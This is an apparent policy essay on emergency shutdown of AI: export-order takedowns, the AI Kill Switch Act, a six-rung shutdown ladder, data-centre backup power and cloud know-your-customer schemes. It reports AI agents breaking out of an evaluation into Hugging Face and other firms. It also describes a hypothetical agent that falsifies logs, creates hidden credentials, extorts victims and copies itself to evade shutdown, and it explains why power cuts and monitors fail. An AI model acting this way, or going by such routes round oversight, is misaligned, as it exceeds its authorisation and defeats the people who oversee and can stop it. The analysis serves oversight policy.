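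The argument that the shutdown was a wrongful stop rests on Anthropic's comparison with other models. If weaker models that stayed online could do everything in Amazon's report, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Organisations lost a tool for defending their systems, and foreign researchers at Anthropic lost access to the model they might have had to fix. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but that claim is about the underlying model's capabilities, and Amazon's report apparently showed only things that weaker models could also do. On the public evidence, a pause of a day or two to check the finding was defensible. Keeping Fable 5 from everyone for 18 days looks like a wrongful stop,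 unless the government had better evidence that it did not disclose.

Suspicions of capture go back to an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to bar defence contractors from doing business with the company, calling it a supply chain risk. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The court also found that Anthropic had a right to a hearing beforehand and did not get one. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*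 (2026) notes that a narrower case about a different supply chain rule was still pending.

The ruling makes a political motive easier to believe, though it did not concern the June letter. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be an "attitude fix", which would not fix a software flaw. But the White House denies any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks. Capture by a rival company seems less likely, at least in Amazon's case, because Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the shutdown.

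The administration's treatment of OpenAI also counts against the idea that it was merely punishing Anthropic. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. OpenAI started with around 20 companies on 26 June. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after what the company called a green light from the government. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order after it had launched its models. Critics were also already asking why the government had singled Anthropic out when it made the request to OpenAI.

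OpenAI complied, although in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* it objected to such arrangements becoming the "long-term default". A request like this is hard to refuse two weeks after a competitor has lost its best models. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. The government can therefore influence many developers with a power it has used on one. OpenAI's tests that July suggest that this influence may not extend to what developers do before release.

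### Review and appeal

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. The department cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and a rule against exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the concern about such services had some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreigner in the world. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

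The main dispute is over the word "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights or source code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of software as outside export controls, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The department's best answer may be distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's outputs and so extracts part of its ability without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay replies that the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source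 code from it.

Even with a strong argument, Anthropic might not have found a court able to review the order. Challenges to federal agency actions usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which was one of the grounds on which Anthropic beat the Pentagon. Congress exempted export controls from that act. In *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, a federal appeals court concluded that this made the Commerce Department's decisions under the export control statute, in effect, unreviewable. Another appeals court allows a narrow set of challenges. According to Justia's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022), a challenger must show, among other things, that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory prohibition. An ambiguous statute helps the government under that test, and the meaning of "release" is at best ambiguous. Constitutional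 claims like those Anthropic won against the Pentagon may be a better route.

No court has ruled on the June order. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and Legion dropped its case after the government lifted the controls, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The Pentagon case took six months to reach final judgment, although the judge temporarily blocked the measures before then. An order that lasts less than three weeks can easily end before a court decides whether it was lawful, and the government remains free to issue another.

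Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set standards and a defined process. Days before the letter, Amodei had proposed a power to block dangerous models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. If emergency orders lapsed after 72 hours unless a second, independent body confirmed them, Lutnick could have acted just as quickly on 12 June, but the government would have had to show that body its evidence by the evening of 15 June to keep the order in force.

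## Emergency shutdown: the AI Kill Switch Act and the power supply

A kill switch, or emergency shutdown system, lets an organisation quickly halt a process that is causing harm. Kill switches are common in refineries and chemical plants, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI has no such switch. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) notes that a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs on many at once.

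In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, calls the controls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies" and says they offer no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a power designed for such emergencies in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* quotes a supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who argues that no current law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models.

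The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal, alongside a Senate bill and another House bill from Representative Tom Kean. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may soon have to start again.

### What the bill would require

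The bill covers a company that operates a sufficiently large AI system, offers it to others through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the total. A system is large enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a developer cannot avoid it by computing more cheaply in its own data centres. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

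The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US networks. Each company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the whole system down

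The Secretary must also consider, but need not require, gentler measures such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. These are the graduated options that Lieu found missing in June.

An emergency order depends on one of four kinds of "covered incident". The first is sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission. Companies would have to report an incident within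 15 days of learning of it.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, but much broader in that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
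|---|---|---|
| Decide that a covered incident has occurred and issue a proportionate order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | None |
| Preserve the weights and operating data, notify users, confirm compliance | Company | As soon as practicable |
| Petition for reconsideration | Company | 48 hours after the order |
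| Answer the petition | Secretary of Homeland Security | Five days, after which silence counts as refusal |
| Ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order | Company | 60 days after the order |

A petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order. The department checks compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress. A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the $20 million fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue from the system. The largest developers could afford the fine for longer, but the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

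### Whether the July incident would count

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and press coverage linked the bill to the break-in. But the draft on Lieu's website is timestamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The break-in drew attention to the bill but did not inspire it, which may be why the bill's text fits the incident so badly.

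The main problem is that an event is a covered incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said the incident occurred during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. The department could argue that this was not red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI had lost control of the environment once its agents reached the internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that the evaluation was still structured testing.

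The exclusion is sensible in purpose, because developers need to find out whether a model will resist shutdown or hide its abilities, and they would test less if every worrying result could trigger an official order. But it should end when a system affects anyone outside the test. Other incidents would fall into the same gap. *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on Lieu's website, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own security tests after the OpenAI disclosure and found three incidents since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies.

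Even without the exclusion, it is doubtful that the July incident would qualify. Nobody died, and the reported damage seems far below $100 million. The agents were looking for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them, so OpenAI could argue that they pursued an intended goal by unintended means. The department would probably have to rely on the agents' evasion of safety restrictions.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, which included one of the models in the incident. The bill covers companies that offer a system to others and earn money from it. OpenAI clearly qualifies through its public products. A broad reading would then extend its duties to every large model it owns, while a narrow reading would exclude any model with no customers and no revenue. CISA could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered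 systems every year. Roll Call reports that the agency would also determine which incidents count, but the bill's text gives it no power to change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to narrow the testing exclusion.

An order might not have helped, because OpenAI discovered that its agents were linked to the break-in only after the main attack. Its staff already had a way to stop the tests in May but did not decide to use it.

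### If the deciding office is wrong, absent or captured

The Act would give the new power to one official, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult two colleagues but does not need their consent. The company's first appeal is a petition to the same Secretary, who can refuse it by ignoring it for five days, even if the order was a mistake. The Act sets no expiry date for the order and no deadline for the court.

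The bill's process is still better than the one Anthropic faced in June. The bill sets out what can justify an order, requires the response to be proportionate, and gives the company a clear route to court, whereas courts have little power to review export controls. The company doesn't have to wait for the Secretary's answer before going to court, and federal appeals courts can suspend an agency's order while they consider the case. The June order would probably fail the bill's test, because the bill covers things that an AI system does against its developer's or operator's intentions, and Amazon had shown only that customers could misuse Fable 5 by getting round its safeguards.

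However, the bill leaves export controls unchanged, so a future Commerce Secretary could send another letter like the one in June. Either office could then act if the other was slow, but a mistake by either could take a company's models offline.

The bill names nobody else who can issue an order if the Secretary is absent or undecided. An acting official might fill a vacancy, but the department could still lack information because it would depend heavily on reports from the companies. Fifteen days is also a long time when much of the damage at Hugging Face took 13 hours. In practice, the developer would remain the only party able to stop a model quickly, so the duty to maintain a working switch may be more valuable than the power to order its use.

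As elsewhere in AI oversight, capture could lead the Secretary to act too readily or not at all. A Secretary hostile to a company could easily find a covered incident, because the bill sets no minimum severity for concealment or loss of control. A coding assistant that deletes a file against instructions and hides the deletion from a monitor might qualify. The company's main protection would then be the proportionality requirement, which a court would have to enforce. A Secretary too close to the industry could never find that an incident had occurred. Nobody could petition for an order, and the Secretary would not have to report to Congress on a decision not to act. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws, so outsiders would struggle to notice the pattern. A yearly count of incidents reported and orders issued could be published without revealing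 the trade secrets and security details that the exemption protects.

The bill provides no way to shut down copies that the developer does not control. The Secretary can give orders only to a covered company, which excludes a thief who runs stolen weights and a developer that publishes its weights and earns less than $500 million from them. Even a covered developer cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

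### The shutdown ladder

When the developer cannot or will not stop a model, someone else has to. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the possible responses on a six-rung ladder. Higher rungs are generally less precise and do more damage to bystanders.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
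| 1 | Detect the problem | Developer, or the company that deploys the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect the AI from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines that the developer does not control |
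| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the company that runs the building | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

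The AI Kill Switch Act operates mainly on the third rung, where the developer still controls the model. The paper argues that such proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

The ladder's six rungs depend on one another, so they offer less protection than six independent layers would. The second rung, for example, is used only after someone has noticed a problem on the first. Colgan and colleagues also give four reasons why the upper rungs might fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could be the common cause of all four, by deceiving or threatening the people in charge and feeding them false data. Unlike contaminated fuel in a set of spare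 diesel generators, an AI could deliberately try to defeat the remaining safeguards.

The paper's claims cover only moderately dangerous systems on hardware that investigators can identify. It excludes more extreme cases because officials might disregard legal obstacles if an AI threatened civilisation, and a power cut would not stop an agent that could copy itself to new machines faster than anyone could detect it. Even in the moderate case, identifying the hardware is difficult because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The places that can run a model are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that can train one.

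### An agent on leased machines

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model and trains it further for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses many customers' computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

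The first rung fails because the agent gives the firm falsified logs. Tamper-evident records would not help, because the entries are false when they are written. The second rung fails because the agent has also created new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list of them. On the third rung, the developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no control over the modified agent or the machines that run it.

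The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not reach this agent. The developer may well be a covered company with a duty to keep a switch, but it cannot carry out a shutdown order. The firm could carry one out, but it is unlikely to earn $500 million from the system, so the duty probably would not apply to it. The data centre's operator only houses the machines.

The remaining option is for the building's operator to disconnect the firm's machines, which it may do at once if investigators show it convincing evidence. If it fears a lawsuit from its customer, it may wait for a court order, which would give the agent time to move elsewhere. Disconnecting the building's networks against the operator's wishes would be slower still, because every carrier serving the building would have to cooperate.

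The licence is the least typical part of this scenario, since developers usually keep the weights of closed models on servers they own or rent. But the scenario works equally well if the firm downloads an open-weight model without needing a licence, so it is a reasonable test of emergency powers even if closed developers never license their weights this way.

### Why cutting the power may not work

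Colgan and colleagues call cutting off a data centre's electricity a weak backstop at best and identify five ways in which an order to do so could fail. One is that the agent may be hard to locate. In the invented case, investigators would have to trace the attacks to a particular building and then to one customer among many. If they found the building but not the machines, they could stop the agent only by cutting off the other customers too, some of which might run essential services.

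Legal and institutional uncertainty could also delay an emergency shutdown. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. They consider the courts the realistic route if private companies do not act voluntarily. A judge could order a disconnection, but the agent might copy itself to other machines before the order took effect.

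Even if an order to cut a data centre's grid power were lawful and immediate, backup power could keep the data centre running. Batteries take over instantly when the grid supply falters, and diesel generators start before the batteries run down. Some data centres use a heavy spinning wheel instead of batteries. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that after switching to backup power a facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

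Two events in Virginia show how well this works. The first began at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, when a device that protects a power line from lightning failed. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025) that the line's automatic attempts to reconnect produced six voltage drops in 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second. In response, 60 data centres (Data Center Dynamics, *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*) using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. Many of them had equipment that counted the voltage drops and, typically after three within a minute, kept the facility on backup until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

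The second event was more than twice as large and happened on 22 July 2026, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, traces it to a mechanical failure on a power line at 7:56 a.m. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup generation. Losing this load disturbed the grid's voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's system fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or nearly 4%.

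In both cases the data centres' own equipment disconnected them from the grid. Nobody was trying to stop the computers, so the events cannot show how a facility would fare if a government cut its supply for days and blocked fuel deliveries. But they show that a facility would keep running for the first hours, when a dangerous agent would be looking for another place to run. To stop the facility sooner, someone would have to switch off the generators and batteries inside the building. An operator willing to allow that could shut down the machines directly, so the sixth rung offers little protection if the fourth fails.

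Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that officials told East Coast data centres to use their own generators in early July so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning. Officials can therefore get data centres to leave the grid in an emergency, but this request was reasonable because the data centres could keep working, whereas a shutdown order would require them to stop.

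Backup generators remove a single point of failure in a data centre's power supply, but they also remove a chokepoint that a government might want in an emergency. Giving up the generators would still be a mistake, because hospitals and banks rely on the same facilities and ordinary power cuts are far more common than rogue AI agents. A sudden disconnection can also harm everyone else on the grid, because frequency and voltage rise when demand disappears. In 2026, PJM's operators coped well with a sudden loss of demand, but they needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within the required limits. An order to disconnect many large data centres at once would need planning with the grid operator.

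New electricity rules may make facilities easier to find. On 16 July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres and similar users, with the first phase due by the end of the year. According to Savalia, NERC's draft criteria would generally register sites with a connected load of at least 20 megawatts. Investigators could use such a register to identify a large site's operator quickly, but it would not list the site's customers or cover smaller sites that can still run a model. The standards are also meant for a different purpose, keeping data centres connected during minor disturbances.

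### Different incidents need different switches

Feldgoise and colleagues describe several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to networks and software. No single level suits every emergency. Each has at least one "intervention owner", the party with technical control of the switch, which may not be the company that developed the AI. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. A network company might block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator might disconnect one chip or every machine in the building.

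If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can restrict the criminal's access without affecting other customers. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and those responsible for them would have to coordinate. The July incident was an escape of this kind. Cancelling customer accounts would not have stopped the agents, because they were running on OpenAI's research network. OpenAI could have stopped the tests, while Hugging Face had to repair its own machines and replace the stolen credentials.

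Having many switches does not necessarily mean that one backs up another. If the developer and the data centre operator can each halt an agent alone, either can cover for the other. But if ten carriers each control one connection to a building, all ten have to act to isolate it, and each is a single point of failure. An emergency plan that depends on all ten carriers can therefore be weaker than one that lists only the developer and the operator.

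Feldgoise and colleagues recommend matching the order to the incident. Officials need to know the source of the problem, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure and how to reach them. They also need a way to verify that the measure worked. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for verification. It also identifies who controls the measure when the problem is a large developer's own service, but for other incidents officials would have to find this out during the emergency. A tested contact list for the main cloud companies, data centres and network carriers would be an inexpensive improvement and would require no new shutdown powers.

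Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. The first objection has less force against Lieu and Moran's bill, which names the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the other two identify real weaknesses. One model can run inside thousands of products, so an order to "shut down" the technology could mean withdrawing the model from all of them or stopping a single faulty agent. The bill also defines incidents loosely, which leaves the Secretary to judge when a model's behaviour is serious enough. More precise wording would help, but a definition that is too exact may miss new kinds of incident, and the bill's exclusion for testing already leaves out the most recent incident.

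### California and the United Kingdom

California is also pursuing a kill switch. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to advance its creation and speed up independent oversight of AI. The two measures complement each other because independent overseers could supply evidence for a shutdown that a developer has reasons to avoid. But an executive order directs state agencies and does not by itself give them new powers over private companies. If California later acquired such powers, it could step in when federal officials fail to act, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state. However, this would also give another authority the ability to order a shutdown wrongly, with effects far beyond California.

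The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in the same month. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports the decision alongside the argument that AI systems created in the United States would overwhelm the country anyway. The argument holds for models on American servers, which British officials cannot turn off. It is weaker for a dangerous agent in a British data centre, where a domestic shutdown power could help.

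Without its own kill switch, Britain also depends more on American companies and officials to stop a dangerous model. A British switch could not reverse a mistaken US shutdown, however. In June, an order from one US official cut off Fable 5 for all customers, including those in Britain, and no British authority could have restored it.

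## Cloud companies as record keepers and enforcers

A company that rents computers to an AI developer can see how heavily the developer uses them and can switch them off. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

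*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government use developers' dependence on cloud companies to oversee them. The scheme is modeled on banking rules that require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious ones. Compute providers would do the same for any customer who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. The government would set the threshold and revise it as technology changed, tell providers what to record and report, build a team in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, and persuade other countries to adopt it.

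Egan and Heim think enforcement through cloud providers has an advantage over export controls on chips. Once a chip has left the country, the US government cannot recall it or see what its owner does with it. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer is using and can end access at any time.

### Four jobs for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea further, comparing compute providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to people who break the rules. Providers would act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

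As a securer, the provider protects the model weights and other secrets that developers keep on its machines. It guards the buildings, updates firmware and keeps customers' work separate. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough to stop opportunistic thieves if the developer is also careful, but almost certainly not enough to stop state-backed hackers.

Record keeping is the easiest role, because providers already record each customer's usage for billing. The records would be most useful after an incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. If an attack comes from rented machines, the provider can look up which customer was renting them.

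A verifier also checks whether what customers say about themselves and their work is true. It might notice, for example, that a company claiming to train several small models is really training one large one.

As an enforcer, the provider restricts or ends a customer's access. Providers already suspend accounts, but stopping one particular model is harder. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that a provider could not stop a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If the Commerce Department had sent its June letter to the companies that host Anthropic's models, they might have had to cut off the older models along with Fable 5. A provider that itself sells access to a model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft did with Fable 5, at least knows which service to withdraw.

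| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Number of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the work would probably run less efficiently |
| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | Yes, at a similar cost |
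| Code, training data and settings | Not normally | The provider never sees them |

The table is based on Heim and colleagues' survey of providers' practices, which included six interviews. The last row shows the most serious limitation for safety. A provider can usually tell that a customer is running a large model, but not what the model is being asked or what it is doing. During OpenAI's July tests, the owner of the machines might have seen busy chips and some traffic to the internet, but it would have had little reason to suspect a break-in.

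Identity checks have a similar limit. Egan and Heim suggest that these checks could stop a rogue AI from renting computers for itself, because the AI would have to present itself as a real legal entity. But the agent in the Brown University scenario worked through its firm's verified billing account, so the check would not have stopped it.

### Checking one training run

Suppose a start-up asks to rent 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. Under a scheme like the one Heim and colleagues describe, the check could go as follows:

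1. The provider compares the request with a list of hardware arrangements large enough to train a frontier model. This one is on the list. Almost all other customers' requests are not, and the provider takes no further action on them.
2. It verifies the start-up's identity and finds out who ultimately owns it. For a risky customer it might commission an intelligence report, as banks sometimes do.
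3. It asks what the chips are for. The start-up declares that it will train several models, each too small to report to the government.
4. It estimates how much computing the start-up has done.
5. It checks whether the pattern of use fits the declaration.
6. If something doesn't fit, it asks for an explanation, and may then limit access or report the customer.

The estimate in step 4 is a multiplication. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations (single additions or multiplications) a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the provider also needs the utilisation, the share of their top speed that they reach on average. At 34%, the total is:

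60,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At this rate, a run would pass that threshold on day 57. Heim and colleagues give a run with the same chips, days and utilisation as an example that just reaches the threshold, so they must be making slightly more cautious assumptions about the hardware.

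Billing records supply everything except the utilisation. Without it, the provider can only calculate the start-up's maximum total, about 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> at full utilisation. The true total is above the threshold only if utilisation averages more than about 21%. To determine whether it does, the provider needs measurements from the chips or a reasonable estimate from their power use.

The total also doesn't show whether the start-up trained one model or five, or simply ran an existing model for its customers. Step 5 has to distinguish these cases. A large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside world. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on data from more than 3,000 AI jobs identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of model was running. But researchers in this field mostly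 ran the jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and nobody was trying to fool the software. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake leads a regulator to investigate an innocent customer, so an uncertain result should prompt questions before a report to the regulator.

A customer could also split a run among several providers, as money launderers split large payments. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing power of the last, so if the threshold were set just above existing models, the customer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one. They also want providers to monitor how fast a customer is computing, in case the customer does part of a run and then moves to another provider.

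However, any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. By Epoch AI's median estimate, OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it used all of it for one training run at 34% utilisation, it would pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two days. A frontier run would still be very hard to hide below such a low threshold, but regulators would also receive reports on many unremarkable runs.

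### What became of the US rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to turn part of this idea into law on 29 January 2024, when it proposed the rule *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. Biden's order required American developers to report their own large training runs, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

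The proposed rule seems never to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still classed it as a proposal in March 2025. A draft bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would order the Department of Commerce to impose much the same identity checks, which would hardly be necessary if they were already in force.

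Since then Congress has concentrated on China. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in another country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the bureau control such rentals but leave the details to later rules. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reported at the end of July that the bill was waiting for a Senate vote. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. Another bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, a provider could stay silent to keep a valuable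 customer.

On 15 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. Advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

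To comply, a data centre operator must know who owns its customers, so the rule introduces a kind of know-your-customer check. But the check concerns where a customer comes from, whereas the 2023 proposal also covered what the customer is building. The rule is not aimed at American developers training dangerous models on American machines, so the records providers keep on them remain mostly a matter of business practice.

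### Three large providers with stakes in their customers

The cloud market is concentrated enough for a regulator to reach most of it through a few companies. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) cites Synergy Research Group figures showing that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 61% of it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Ownership of AI chips is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

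This makes a large training run difficult to hide, but it also means a few companies would hold most of the records. Several of them have a financial interest in the developers they would report on.

| Provider | Share of cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | Ties to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | Has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | 19% | Held about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025 |
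| Google | 16% | Owns Google DeepMind; held about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 |
| SpaceX | 3% | Owns the developer xAI; rents computers to Anthropic and Google |
| Anthropic | 2% | Is itself a frontier developer |

Microsoft also earns revenue by running OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that since April 2026 OpenAI no longer receives a share of this revenue. Microsoft could therefore lose sales income, as well as money as a shareholder, if it reported a problem that took one of those models offline.

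Heim and colleagues accept that such ties give a provider and a developer unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They recommend outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep the two companies sufficiently independent. A provider that broke the rules could lose its operating licence or its access to advanced chips. Competition law might also limit the closest partnerships. These are reasonable answers, but most need a regulator with inspectors and legal powers, and the providers were meant to spare the government some of that work.

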